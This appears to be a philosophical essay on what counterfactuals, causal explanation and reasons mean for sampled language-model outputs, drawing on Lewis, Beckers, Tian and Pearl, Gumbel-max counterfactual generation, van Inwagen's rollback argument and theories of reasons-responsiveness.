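The actual output *y* appears on the left but not on the right, so the model's actual answer gives no information about what it would have answered without the consideration. Researchers agree that this holds for greedy decoding, where the prompt fixes the output. Beckers argues that it also holds under sampling.

He represents the model as a network of variables, each with a probability distribution that depends on its "parents", the variables that directly influence it. Observing a run shows how each variable turned out given its parents' actual values, but under his rule it gives no information about how the variable would have turned out given other values. If the parents keep their values, the variable keeps its value too, and otherwise it is drawn afresh. In a language model, every token depends on all the text before it, including the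 whole prompt, so changing the prompt changes the parent values of every generated token, and the entire output is drawn afresh.

On this approach, as on Lewis's, the run contains no hidden fact about the alternative. For the interview, it gives a 60% probability that the answer would have been no without the team. It also works for commercial models whose sampling software outsiders cannot inspect, because it only requires running them. But Beckers says explicitly that practical convenience is no argument for a view about what counterfactuals mean.

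Suppose we change a comma in the application and the probability of "yes" stays at exactly 60%. Under the simple semantics, the changed prompt gives a fresh draw, so there is a 40% chance that the answer would have been no. The comma therefore appears to have made the difference with probability 0.4, even though it has no influence on the output distribution. Any harmless edit would get the same 0.4, so we should subtract it from the 0.6 for the team. This leaves 0.2, the difference between the probabilities of "yes" with and without the team.

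Beckers could reply that nothing is wrong here, because a genuinely random process need not repeat its result when we imagine it running again. But when a coin lands heads, many people tend to think it would still have landed heads if someone across the street had been wearing a different hat.

### Equal probabilities, opposite counterfactuals

The probabilities alone cannot settle the dispute. Tian and Pearl (2013, first published in 2000) point out in *Probabilities of Causation* that such questions depend on the process that generates the data, even without confounding. Beckers gives a short proof with two variables, an input *X* and an output *Y*. Here *X* can stand for whether the prompt mentions the team and *Y* for whether the answer is yes.

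If the sampling is really deterministic, the hidden random number sorts runs into four groups, according to what the model would do with and without the information. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 30% with the team and 50% without it (Beckers's example needs a consideration that lowers the probability). Here are two ways to divide up the runs:

| What the random number makes the model do | First sampler | Second sampler |
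|---|---|---|
| Yes only with the team | 30% | 0% |
| Yes only without the team | 50% | 20% |
| Yes either way | 0% | 30% |
| No either way | 20% | 50% |

Both samplers answer yes in 30% of runs when the prompt mentions the team and 50% when it doesn't, so we could not tell them apart from any number of runs. But if the prompt mentions the team and the answer is yes, the same run without the team would certainly have produced a no from the first sampler and a yes from the second.

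The quantity that differs here is the probability of necessity, which González and Nori (2024) define in *Does Reasoning Emerge?* as the probability that the outcome would have been different without the cause, given that both occurred. Tian and Pearl derived the bounds that observable probabilities place on it, and the derivation is short when an experimenter can add or delete the consideration.

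Let *p* be the probability of the answer with the consideration, *q* its probability without it, and *s* the share of runs that would give the answer either way. Of the runs that give the answer when the consideration is present, a fraction *s/p* would have given it anyway, so the probability of necessity is

$$PN = \frac{p - s}{p}$$

We cannot observe *s*, but it cannot exceed *p* or *q*. Nor can it be so small that the groups add up to more than 100%, which means that it is at least *p* + *q* − 1. Putting the largest and smallest possible values of *s* into the formula gives

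$$\max\left(0, \frac{p-q}{p}\right) \le PN \le \min\left(1, \frac{1-q}{p}\right)$$

For the interview, *s* can be anything from 0 to 0.4, so the probability that the team made the difference lies between 1/3 and 1. These bounds cannot be tightened without further assumptions. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) calls Tian and Pearl's bounds sharp, meaning that each value they allow holds in some causal model. The bounds assume nothing about the mechanism, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how partial knowledge of it can narrow them.

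How much the bounds leave open depends on the probabilities:

| Probability with and without | Lower bound | Fresh draw | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% and 3% (Lewis's example) | 96.6% | 97% | 100% |
| 60% and 40% (the interview) | 33.3% | 60% | 100% |
| 99% and 90% | 9.1% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 1% and 0.1% | 90% | 99.9% | 100% |

Lewis's opponent says there is a 97% probability that *e* would not have happened without *c*, which is the figure for a fresh draw. If he believes in a hidden fact, he can say only that the probability is between 96.6% and 100%. In his example the difference hardly matters, and with 99% and 90% it matters even less, because the two probabilities leave little room for disagreement. The difference matters much more in the interview.

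The lower bound, 1 − *q/p*, depends only on the factor by which the consideration multiplies the probability. In Lewis's examples that factor is ten, so the bound is 90%. If a consideration more than doubles the probability, the bound is above 50%, which is the arithmetic behind the doubling-of-risk rule in law.

The true value equals the lower bound if the consideration is monotonic, meaning that adding it never turns a "yes" into a "no". González and Nori use a formula that assumes this. If every prompt includes the information about the team, the formula gives (0.6 − 0.4)/0.6, or one third. But they use it to test whether a model's answers respect the logical relations between facts, for instance that a number must be divisible by 3 to be divisible by 6. Over the numbers from 1 to 400, the true probability of necessity is 1, and they estimated 0.984 from GPT-4's answers, half of which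 were replies to hypothetical questions about the numbers. Their estimate therefore measures how well the model reasons about a counterfactual, not whether one of its own answers would have changed.

### Keeping the noise fixed

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describe samplers designed to give a definite answer to what the same run would have produced under a different prompt. Both use the Gumbel-max trick. For every token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a separate random number from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a long upper tail. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability and outputs the token with the highest total. This procedure chooses each token with exactly the probability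 the model assigned to it. To find the counterfactual output, one changes the prompt, computes the new probabilities and adds the same random numbers as before.

In one run of the interview model, the random numbers are 0.3 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". With the team, "yes" scores log 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.21 and "no" scores log 0.4 + 0.5 = −0.42, so the answer is yes. Without the team, "yes" scores −0.62 and "no" scores −0.01, so the answer would have been no. If the number for "yes" had been 1.2, the answer would have been yes in both cases. Of the runs that answer yes with the team, one third would have answered no without it, so this method gives the lower bound.

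Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step, so they can recover the exact noise of a run and compute one definite alternative. They note that reusing the seed is not enough if you change a word partway through an output, because the new text starts from a longer input and the random numbers no longer line up with the same positions. Ravfogel and colleagues start from text whose noise nobody recorded, so they draw noise at random from the values that could have produced the text. This yields a plausible alternative but not a definite one. They use this method to study changes to the model itself. After editing a model to place the Louvre in Rome, they took 75 sentences the original model had written about the Louvre in Paris and generated a counterfactual version of each. Only 54.6% of these put the museum in Rome.

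Chatzi and colleagues tested how much of the original text the method preserves. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a golden island and loses everything, then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. When the model continued with fresh random noise, the story diverged after a few words. When it reused the original noise, the story followed the first version until the captain caught sight of the island, but the new name, which ought to be irrelevant, changed the ending to one where she is reunited with a lost love. They also replaced a single token in answers to 2,000 questions, and the text that followed stayed closer to the original when the noise was reused than when it was fresh.

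Fixing the noise has advantages besides similarity. The Gumbel-max method is counterfactually stable, meaning that the output switches to a different token only if the change multiplies that token's probability by a larger factor than the original token's. Suppose the prompt mentioned the team and the model answered no. Deleting the mention makes "no" more probable, so the answer would certainly still have been no. That fits the thought that a fact in the applicant's favour could not be what got her rejected. Under a fresh draw, there is a 40% chance that she would have been invited if the application had not mentioned the team. Stability also handles the comma example, since an edit that changes no probabilities cannot change the answer.

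Using the same noise for both runs also saves computing time. If we estimate the effect of the team by comparing pairs of runs, one with the information and one without, the difference between the two answers has a variance of 0.48 when the runs are independent and 0.16 when they share the same noise. Sharing the noise therefore gives the same precision with a third as many pairs.

None of this shows that stability describes what would really have happened. Chatzi and colleagues themselves cite Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal's argument that it is appropriate only where knowledge of the subject supports it. Beckers regards it as a bias towards outputs close to the original, which is useful for some purposes and harmful for others. For example, someone explaining an output often looks for a small change in the prompt that would have produced a very different output, and a method that favours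 similar outputs makes such changes harder to find.

Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of Gumbel noise by citing a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In this model, each option has a fixed score plus a random fluctuation, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. If there are more than two options and the fluctuations are independent and identically distributed, the model produces softmax probabilities only when the fluctuations follow the Gumbel distribution. They admit that their defense is mainly an appeal to precedent. It supports using Gumbel noise if one treats a language model as Thurstone's chooser, but it gives no reason to think that the software behind a given chatbot works that way.

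### Three possible answers

With two possible answers, inverse-transform sampling and the Gumbel-max method agree on what the same run would have produced without the consideration, but with three they can disagree. Suppose the model recommends an applicant for one of three posts, A, B or C. The probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20% when the prompt mentions that she has led a team, and 20%, 30% and 50% when it does not. If the prompt mentions the team and the model recommends B, the two methods can give different answers about which post it would have recommended without the mention.

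If the sampler uses inverse-transform sampling with the options in the order A, B, C, the model recommended B because the random number lay between 0.5 and 0.8. Without the team, numbers up to 0.2 give A, numbers from 0.2 to 0.5 give B, and the rest give C, so the model would certainly have recommended C with the same random number.

If B is listed first, the numbers below 0.3 give B with the team, and they also give B without it, so the model would certainly have recommended B again. Ravfogel and colleagues object to inverse-transform sampling because such results depend on the order of the answers, which is arbitrary.

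With the Gumbel-max method, B is recommended again only if its score also beats the others after the change. B's own probability is the same in both conditions, so it must beat A at A's higher probability, 0.5, and C at C's higher probability, also 0.5. The chance of that is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5), or about 0.23. Dividing by 0.3, the probability that B was recommended originally, gives a 77% chance that it would be recommended again. In the other 23% of cases the recommendation would have been C, never A, because A's probability falls when the team is deleted.

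Beckers has shown that stability can be imposed without hidden noise. The method starts from the probabilities of a fresh draw, excludes the answers that stability forbids and rescales the rest. Here that leaves B and C, in the ratio 30 to 50.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-transform, order A, B, C | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Inverse-transform, order B, A, C | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gumbel-max | 0% | 77% | 23% |
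| Fresh draw restricted by stability | 0% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Simple semantics | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The Gumbel-max method and the restricted fresh draw both satisfy stability, but they give different answers about whether B or C is the more likely alternative. Stability alone therefore does not determine which is more likely, and Beckers argues that whatever the Gumbel-max method adds to stability is a side effect of requiring a deterministic model.

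### Making the difference on one occasion

In the interview example, the different methods at least agree about totals. Here is what each of them implies for 1,000 applicants who have led a team, of whom the model invites 600:

| Method | Invited, but would have been rejected without the team | Rejected, but would have been invited without the team | Net gain in invitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise | 200 | 0 | 200 |
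| Simple semantics | 360 | 160 | 200 |
| Upper bound | 600 | 400 | 200 |

Experiments can confirm the net gain, but not how many of the 600 runs owe their invitations to having led a team. The first column gives that number, and it varies threefold. It is at least 200 on every method that sorts runs by hidden noise. On Lewis's view there is no such number, because where the chance is genuine there is no fact about what any one of those runs would have produced.

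Even if the question, taken literally, has an answer for real software, that answer can depend on the order in which the software lists the options. Suppose two companies host the same model, and their software differs only in that the first company's lists post B second and the other's lists it first. Both receive the same application, compute the same probabilities and recommend B. At the first company, the model would have recommended C if the applicant had not led a team. At the second, it would have recommended B anyway. The applicant, the prompt and the model's processing of both are the same at the two companies, so it is hard to believe that the team was the model's reason for recommending B at only one of them.

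The example also separates making a difference from raising a probability. The team leaves the probability of B at exactly 30%, so the recommendation does not depend causally on the team in Lewis's sense. Lewis allows a cause to leave the probability of its effect unchanged if a chain of dependence connects the two, but a single-token recommendation has no sampled event in between to form such a chain. Yet at the first company, the team is certain to pass the flip test. Human choices may depend on equally arbitrary details, such as which neuron happened to fire first, but that is a reason to doubt the flip test for those choices too, rather than to defend it, since we would not normally say that the order in which neurons fire decides what somebody's reason was.

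If an applicant asks whether she would have been rejected without her experience, a company that recorded the random numbers can replay the run with the sentence about her experience deleted and tell her what its own software would have done. A company that didn't record them, or that rents a model whose sampler it cannot inspect, can tell her only that the probability she would have been rejected is between one third and one. If the sampling was genuinely random, the most anyone can tell her is that her experience raised the probability of an invitation from 40% to 60%.

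## Whether a reason can explain a choice left to chance

An applicant who learns that her experience raised her chance of an interview from 40% to 60% may think that this does not explain her invitation. The same application, with the same sentence about the team, could also have ended in rejection. Philosophers raise this doubt about human decisions that nothing beforehand determines, and it can grow into an argument that nobody makes such decisions for reasons. Applied to the interview, the argument has three premises:

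1. The considerations in the prompt led to a yes, but they could also have led to a no.
2. If the same considerations could have led to either answer, they do not explain why the model gave this one.
3. If a consideration does not explain why the model gave its answer, the model did not give that answer for that reason.

It follows that the model did not say yes for the reason that the applicant has led a team.

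Sampling makes the first premise true, even if the chance is simulated and a stored random number fixed the result. That number is not a consideration, because it counts neither for nor against interviewing anyone. Whether the other two premises are true depends on what it takes to explain why something happened.

### Plain and contrastive questions

Lewis argues in *Philosophical Papers, Volume II* that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. The causes of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, and each of these has causes of its own. Nobody gives the whole history, so a good answer gives the part the questioner wants.

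Adding "rather than" to a why-question is one way to ask for a particular part of an event's causal history. Why did Lewis go to Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington? He went because Monash University invited him. It would be wrong to answer that he likes places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains. That was among the causes of his visit, but it would also have been among the causes of a visit to any of the other places. The answer to a *contrastive* question like this must distinguish the actual causal history from the one the alternative would have had. A *plain* question has no "rather than", and any part of the causal history can help to answer it.

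Lewis says that a chance outcome has exactly the history that the other outcome would have had. So the contrastive question, why this outcome happened rather than the other, has no answer, however probable or improbable the outcome was. But the event still has causes, and citing them answers the plain question of why it happened. That is why we readily explain events we believe to be chancy, yet also think there is no reason why a chance process gave one result rather than another.

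On this view, "Why did the model say yes?" can have the answer "Because she has led a team", but "Why did it say yes rather than no?" has no answer. Someone who accepts Lewis's own theory of causation may doubt that an increase in probability from 40% to 60% is large enough to make her having led a team a cause, but Lewis intends his account of explanation to work with any theory of probabilistic causation. If any increase is enough for causation, then the premise that considerations explain nothing when they could have led to either answer is false for plain questions like the first.

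Philosophers have disagreed about whether improbable events can be explained at all, as Sober (2020) recounts in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*. Carl Hempel held that a hypothesis cannot explain an event if it gives that event a probability below 0.5, and Wesley Salmon and Richard Jeffrey replied that it can, even if the probability is very low. Hempel's rule would allow an explanation of a yes that had a 60% chance, but not of a yes whose chance had risen from 10% to 40%.

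Lewis sides against Hempel and prefers Peter Railton's model of explanation. An explanation in this model derives the chance that the event had, whether high or low, from laws and particular facts, and then states that the event occurred. We almost never know enough to derive the chance of an everyday event, but anyone with a language model's weights can derive the chance of its output. The prompt, the network and the temperature together entail that "yes" has a probability of 60%, and the log records that the software drew "yes".

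But this derivation uses every word of the prompt, so it does not single out the sentence about the team. Salmon's famous example has the same defect. A man takes birth control pills, no man who takes them becomes pregnant, and so he does not become pregnant. The derivation is valid, but the pills do not explain why he isn't pregnant. To find which words mattered, we still have to compare the probabilities with and without them.

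### Contrastive explanation without determinism

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, rejects Lewis's halfway position. He argues that if we can explain chance events at all, we can also explain why one happened rather than another. On his account, someone who asks "Why E rather than F?" takes it for granted that one of the two occurred. So we take this for granted too, and ask whether a factor X still makes a difference to the probability of E:

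$$P(E \mid X \text{ and } (E \text{ or } F)) \neq P(E \mid E \text{ or } F)$$

In the interview the answer is always yes or no, so it makes no difference if we assume this. The team makes "yes" more probable, so it helps explain why the model said yes rather than no.

When there are three options, the account can give different results depending on which alternative we compare the choice with. In the earlier example, the model recommends the applicant for post A, B or C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% if the prompt mentions the team, and 20%, 30% and 50% if it does not. Suppose the model recommends B. Given that it recommended either B or C, the probability of B is 60% with the team and 37.5% without it. Given that it recommended either A or B, the figures are reversed. So on this account, the applicant's team leadership helps to explain why the model recommended B rather than C, but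 the model recommended B rather than A despite it.

Ordinary explanations depend in the same way on the alternative being considered. In an example from *Contrastive Explanation* (2012), the claim that Adam ate the apple because he was hungry can be true if the alternative was giving the apple back to Eve, and false if the alternative was eating a pear.

Lewis's own theory of causation also gives a reason to side with Hitchcock. Suppose a consideration raises the probability of "yes" from 5% to 95%. If the model says yes, the consideration is a cause of the answer by Lewis's definition, because the answer would have been much less probable without it. If the model says no, the consideration isn't a cause of the answer, because it made "no" much less probable. The causal history of "yes" therefore includes the consideration, while the causal history of "no" does not. By Lewis's own test, that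 difference should explain why the model said yes rather than no. He could reply that the same events came before the answer in both cases, and that none of them settled it. But then he would be using "causal history" to mean everything that came before, whether or not it was a cause.

Sober accepts contrastive explanations that rely on probabilities, but holds that a hypothesis cannot explain why E happened rather than A if it makes E no more probable than A. On this rule, a 60% chance of yes and a 40% chance of no can explain why the model said yes rather than no, but not why it said no rather than yes.

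Lewis and Hitchcock disagree about what an answer to "Why this rather than that?" has to cite. Lewis requires something that settled the outcome, which chance rules out by definition, while Hitchcock requires only something that raised the odds of this over that.

### Whether acting for a reason requires a contrast

If Lewis is right, nothing explains why the model said yes rather than no. The argument against reasons then needs a stronger third premise, that a consideration was the model's reason for its answer only if the consideration explains why the model gave that answer *rather than the other*.

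Lewis's trip to Melbourne is a counterexample. His liking for good friends and trains does not explain why he went there rather than to Oxford, but it is surely one of the reasons he went, and the example does not depend on chance. Davidson's "because" condition doesn't require a contrast either. If the thought of the noise moved the woman to hoover at seven in the morning, she hoovered because of the noise. Why she hoovered rather than mowed the lawn is a separate question.

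Philosophers who demand contrastive explanations usually have moral responsibility in mind. Elzein (2019) describes the view that we can hold someone responsible for a choice only if we can causally explain why she made it rather than some alternative. Neil Levy argues for this view from the premise that responsibility for a choice is always responsibility for choosing one thing rather than another, such as stealing a necklace rather than leaving it. He infers that an account of responsibility must explain why the thief chose to steal the necklace rather than leave it.

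Widerker and Schnall (2015), in *On the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, reply that we can explain why the thief is *to blame* for stealing the necklace rather than leaving it without being able to explain why he *stole* it rather than leaving it. If he knew that stealing it was wrong and could have refrained, he is to blame, even if nothing explains why his greed outweighed his scruples this time. The case also counts against the stronger third premise, since he stole the necklace because he wanted it, whether or not anything explains why that desire prevailed.

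Widerker and Schnall also suggest a modest way to explain the difference between two such outcomes, which is to explain each one separately. If the thief steals, it is because he wants the necklace, and if he refrains, it is because stealing is wrong. For the interview model, the team might explain the runs that end in yes, and a gap in the applicant's employment record might explain the runs that end in no. Both considerations are in the prompt in every run. Explaining each outcome separately gives a reason for each answer, but it doesn't tell us why one consideration prevailed in a given run.

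### Rolling back the universe

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen presents the best-known argument that chance undermines choice, the *rollback argument*, in his 2000 paper "Free Will Remains a Mystery". Alice has to decide whether to lie or tell the truth, and neither the past nor the laws of nature settle which she will do. After she decides, God returns the universe to the moment before her decision and lets events unfold again, a thousand times. In the passage that Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes, Alice tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times, counting her original decision. Van Inwagen expects anyone watching to become convinced that what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance. Her original decision was no different, so it was a matter of chance too.

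The argument is a problem for *libertarians*, who hold that we have free will and that we could not have it if everything were determined. Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, sets it out in three steps:

- If Alice's decision is undetermined, the proportion of lies over many replays will almost certainly settle down to some definite number, say 30%.
- If it does, then before she decided there was a definite objective probability, 30%, that she would lie.
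- An act that has a definite objective probability beforehand is not free.

Most critics attack the last step of van Inwagen's argument, but Buchak attacks the first. Van Inwagen expects the proportion of lies to settle because of the law of large numbers. But this law applies only to repeated trials with a fixed probability, and he is still trying to show that Alice's decision has a probability. In his story, Alice could lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The proportion of lies would then swing between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever. A libertarian can therefore hold that free acts are undetermined and have no probability.

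Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, thinks that Buchak is right about the replays but that libertarians cannot accept her solution. Free agents must be able to act rationally, so the influence of their reasons must tend to reflect how strong they think those reasons are. If Alice thinks the reasons for telling the truth are much stronger, they should influence her more, although they do not determine what she does. Schlosser cannot see how reasons could influence an undetermined choice to different degrees except by making it more or less probable. He adds that the probabilities need not be exact, since "about 0.8" or "much more likely than lying" is enough.

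If he is right, the objection that choices left to chance are not made for reasons is mistaken, because reasons act on undetermined choices through probabilities. This doesn't rescue free will. Schlosser distinguishes the control of being influenced by one's reasons from the control of selecting which open option to take. If Alice's reasons raise the probability that she lies to 0.7 and then cause her to lie, she has the first kind of control but seems to lack the second.

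### Libertarian replies

Robert Kane accepts that nobody can guarantee beforehand which option they will take in an undetermined choice. *A New Role for Rollbacks* reports that he thinks another kind of control is enough for free will: the ability to bring about whichever option you most want, when you want to and for your own reasons, without anyone forcing you. Alice can have this kind of control in every replay, because whether she lies or tells the truth, she does what she wanted to do.

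*A New Role for Rollbacks* objects that Alice cannot control how often she lies across the replays. Someone who freely chooses the colour of every pixel in a picture can also choose to make the whole picture mostly blue. But if each of Alice's decisions has a 30% chance of being a lie, she cannot make the lies add up to 80% of a long series. The paper infers that, because she has no alternative for the series, she did not have the right kind of alternative in any single decision.

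Other libertarians give the agent a power to cause choices that does not reduce to the influence of her beliefs and desires. Derk Pereboom objects that if the agent were free to go either way each time, it would be an incredible coincidence for her choices to match the probabilities that physics assigns. Timothy O'Connor's position makes the match less surprising. Schlosser reports that O'Connor denies that reasons are causes, but holds that recognising a reason raises the agent's objective propensity to act on it.

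Carl Ginet, whom *A New Role for Rollbacks* cites, points out that the threat depends on what probabilities are. If the probability that Alice lies only summarizes how often people like her lie, then her choices help to determine the probability, and it does not govern her. Widerker and Schnall deny that watching the replays would have the effect van Inwagen expects. We normally think that people who act deliberately control what they do, and Widerker and Schnall see no reason why we would stop thinking so after the thousandth replay.

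Pruss (2022) uses the replays to argue against van Inwagen. He sorts the possible patterns into three kinds and argues that one would be evidence against the agent's control, while another would be neutral or evidence against it. The third must then be neutral or evidence for control, because a hypothesis cannot lose support under every possible observation.

None of these replies requires the agent's reasons to determine what she does, and van Inwagen's argument does not depend on her lacking reasons, as his own examples show. In one, a man knows something discreditable about a friend who is running for office. Loyalty gives him a reason to keep silent, and his duty as a citizen gives him a reason to tell the press. He knows that there is a 57% chance he will keep silent, and that 43% of a million perfect duplicates of him would tell. Van Inwagen argues that the man could not in good conscience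 promise to keep silent, and so should not think that he is able to keep silent. But if he does keep silent, we would naturally say that he did it out of loyalty.

### Replaying a language model

Running a model many times on one prompt is close to van Inwagen's thought experiment, and his million duplicates resemble a million copies of a model at work on the same application. But there are differences:

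| | Alice's replays | Repeated runs of the interview model |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone carry them out? | No | Yes |
| What stays the same each time? | The entire universe | The prompt, the network and the sampling settings |
| How do we know the probabilities? | We infer them from the replays, if they settle | The network computes them before the draw |
| What settles the outcome? | Alice's decision | A random draw by software after the network has done its work |

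If we restored the entire machine, as God restores Alice's universe, we would also restore any simulated random number, so we have to vary that number between runs.

For models, this settles Buchak's dispute with van Inwagen. Every run is an independent draw with the same probability, so by the law of large numbers the proportion of yeses almost certainly approaches 60%. Ginet's response is not available either, since the software computes the probability before drawing the answer from it. Resampling also shows that the kind of influence Schlosser describes exists. The considerations in a prompt make undetermined answers more or less probable, to different degrees.

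No number of runs could show whether an act with a definite probability can be free, or whether explaining an answer requires saying why the model gave it rather than another. Van Inwagen, Kane, Lewis and Hitchcock could agree on all the frequencies and still disagree about both questions.

The place of the draw also matters. Widerker and Schnall distinguish a car that may or may not start from a person who may or may not lie. Whether the car starts is mere chance, but what the person does is something she does herself. A sampled one-word answer is more like the car, since the software's draw is not responsive to any of the considerations. One might therefore think that the sampler interrupts the path from reasons to answer. (When a model writes out its reasoning first, it samples that text too, so there chance also enters earlier.)

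In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo describes a case that helps to test this. Clara is deciding whether to turn a key and so accept a bet. Without her knowledge, scientists have put a device in her brain that sometimes switches on just before she decides, scrambling her deliberation and giving her a 50% chance of turning the key. By coincidence, her chance is also 50% when the device stays off. If the device switches on and she turns the key, her choice makes as much sense to her in light of her reasons as it would have if the device had stayed off, but Shabo says it is not based on those reasons in the same way.

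The device removes the influence of Clara's reasons by replacing whatever probabilities they had produced with 50% each. An ordinary sampler uses the probabilities that the considerations produced. Doing to the model what the scientists did to Clara would mean ignoring the network's output and tossing a fair coin. The team would then have no influence on the answer, because the probability of "yes" would be 50% with or without it.

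Clara's case also shows a limit of van Inwagen's method. However often we replay her decision, she turns the key half the time, whether the device is on or off. Each replay restores the same reasons, so we can't learn from the frequencies alone whether those reasons matter. To find out, we have to change the reasons and see whether the frequencies change, and with a model anyone can do this by editing the prompt.

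Shabo argues that Clara's choice is no more up to her without the device than with it. He grants that her choice may be based on her reasons when the device is off, but objects that it still isn't up to her which of her competing reasons prevails. So even a defender of an argument like van Inwagen's can accept that people act for reasons in choices left to chance.

### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies similar ideas to language models and concludes that they are not morally responsible for what they produce. He holds that a responsible agent must be able to commit to an action, which requires mental states that mean something to the agent itself and the capacity to regard its actions as its own. Keshet thinks a model's outputs have only the meaning that we give them, just as a thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the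 people who read it. He considers the suggestion that a model chooses among alternatives because it can answer the same prompt differently, and replies that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship".

That reply is convincing, since a roulette wheel gives different results from what seem to be the same starting conditions, and it chooses nothing. But the reply shows only that chance does not supply agency, and leaves open whether chance takes agency away.

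Greedy decoding would remove the chance, but Keshet would still deny that the model is responsible, because its outputs would still have no meaning for it and it would still not regard them as its own. Now suppose a person weighs competing reasons, acts on the one she judges best and regards the act as hers, but a quantum event in her brain meant there was a 40% chance that she would have done something else. She still meets all of Keshet's conditions, since he says that free will depends on responding to reasons and owning one's actions, not on indeterminism. He could object that she has less rational control if chance might have led her to do what she judged worse, but that would be a further argument, of the kind van Inwagen gives, and Keshet does not make it.

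Keshet's more serious objection is that statistical correlations govern a model's behaviour, and that the model does not evaluate reasons or recognise them as reasons. This concerns where the 60% comes from, and would apply equally if the figure were 100%. His support for it is partly out of date, because he says that developers do not use sampling in training. That is true when a model learns to predict human-written text, but developers also train models, especially reasoning models, by sampling many answers and making the high-scoring ones more probable. A model's probabilities can therefore reflect how well answers scored as well as how often people write them. Still, a model can do well at a task without recognising reasons. For example, it could learn to favour applicants who have led a team without treating that as a point in their favour.

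## Which influences on the probabilities count as reasons

The rise from 40% to 60% looks the same whether or not the model treats team leadership as a point in the applicant's favour. Many things raise the probability of an answer without supporting it.

### Influences that support nothing

The order of the options is one influence on the probabilities. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had a language model write a baseline résumé for each of 14 jobs, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones, so they knew which version was stronger. They showed pairs of résumés to four open-weight models in both orders and asked which candidate was better, allowing ties. All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second: 58% more often for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% more often for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two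 models picked it less than half the time. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best in last place and worse the nearer it was to the top.

Roy and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, so their percentages describe many pairs of résumés and not the output distribution for one prompt. Irrelevant text also changes probabilities. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports the average probability that models assign to the verdict "It's wrong" over a set of moral scenarios. Adding negative but irrelevant text raised this average from 12% to 33% for the small model Qwen3-4B, but only from 29% to 33% for GPT-4.1.

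An influence of this kind can be as large as that of evidence. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimates how much each feature of a product listing contributes to an AI shopping agent's choices. In one set of estimates, a place in the top row adds 0.659 to a product's score, and each one-unit increase in the logarithm of price subtracts 1.957. A seller would therefore have to cut the price by about 29% to match the effect of a place in the top row.

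*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models are less sensitive to the position of an answer, and that asking models to think step by step makes almost all of them less sensitive to it. Still, a theory that counts anything that raises an output's probability as a reason for it would imply that DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes preferred a candidate for the reason that her résumé came second.

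### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

In work on moral responsibility, the most influential account of what it takes to respond to reasons comes from Fischer and Ravizza (2012). *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book they first published in 1998, examines what kind of control makes people responsible for what they do. Their test applies to the whole process that produces an action, which they call the mechanism. It gives the conditions a process must meet to respond to reasons at all, but it does not identify the particular reason behind an act.

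*Strong* reasons-responsiveness requires an agent to recognise and act on sufficient reason to do otherwise whenever she has it. This is too demanding, because a weak-willed shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and steals anyway doesn't meet the requirement, yet he is surely to blame.

*Weak* reasons-responsiveness requires only that in some possible scenario the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, recognises it and does otherwise. This condition is too easy to meet. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter whom nothing could stop except the sight of a teenager reading *Ham on Rye* in the café next door. He meets the condition, but we wouldn't say he is in control of his stealing. Adding more triggers doesn't help. McKenna recounts Fischer and Ravizza's point that an agent who would also respond to a Beatles song or a smell of garlic is no less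 bizarre.

Fischer and Ravizza settle on *moderate* reasons-responsiveness, which sets a higher standard for recognising reasons than for reacting to them. The agent must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern. She has to see how they fit together, why one is stronger than another, and that if one is sufficient, a stronger one is too. Fischer and Ravizza imagine a third party interviewing her about actual and hypothetical cases to find out whether her answers make sense. Her reactions don't have to follow a pattern, and she only needs to act on a sufficient reason in some possible scenario. This is because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism able to react to one sufficient reason can react to any.

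Critics have argued that this second condition is too weak. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) discusses a counterexample that the philosopher Alfred Mele built to show that weak reactivity is inadequate. McKenna thinks the account has to specify how much weaker reacting to reasons may be than recognising them, and credits Mele with the remark that this is hard to do.

### Reacting when any answer is possible

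The second condition rules out almost nothing for a sampled model, because softmax gives every token some probability at any temperature above zero. If the logit for "no" is 20 below the logit for "yes", the model still outputs "no" about twice in a billion runs at temperature 1. So for every application that gives the model sufficient reason to output "no", there is a possible run in which it does.

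A program that never reads the application and says yes 60% of the time would also satisfy the condition. Top-p truncation or greedy decoding can remove the guarantee by ruling out "no", but then whether a model can react to reasons would depend on a decoding setting. *Against Coercion* (2026) claims that weak reasons-responsiveness is enough for artificial agents and that current language models arguably show some. If "weak" has Fischer and Ravizza's sense, sampling alone makes it possible for a model to do otherwise, so whether current models meet the standard depends only on whether they recognise reasons.

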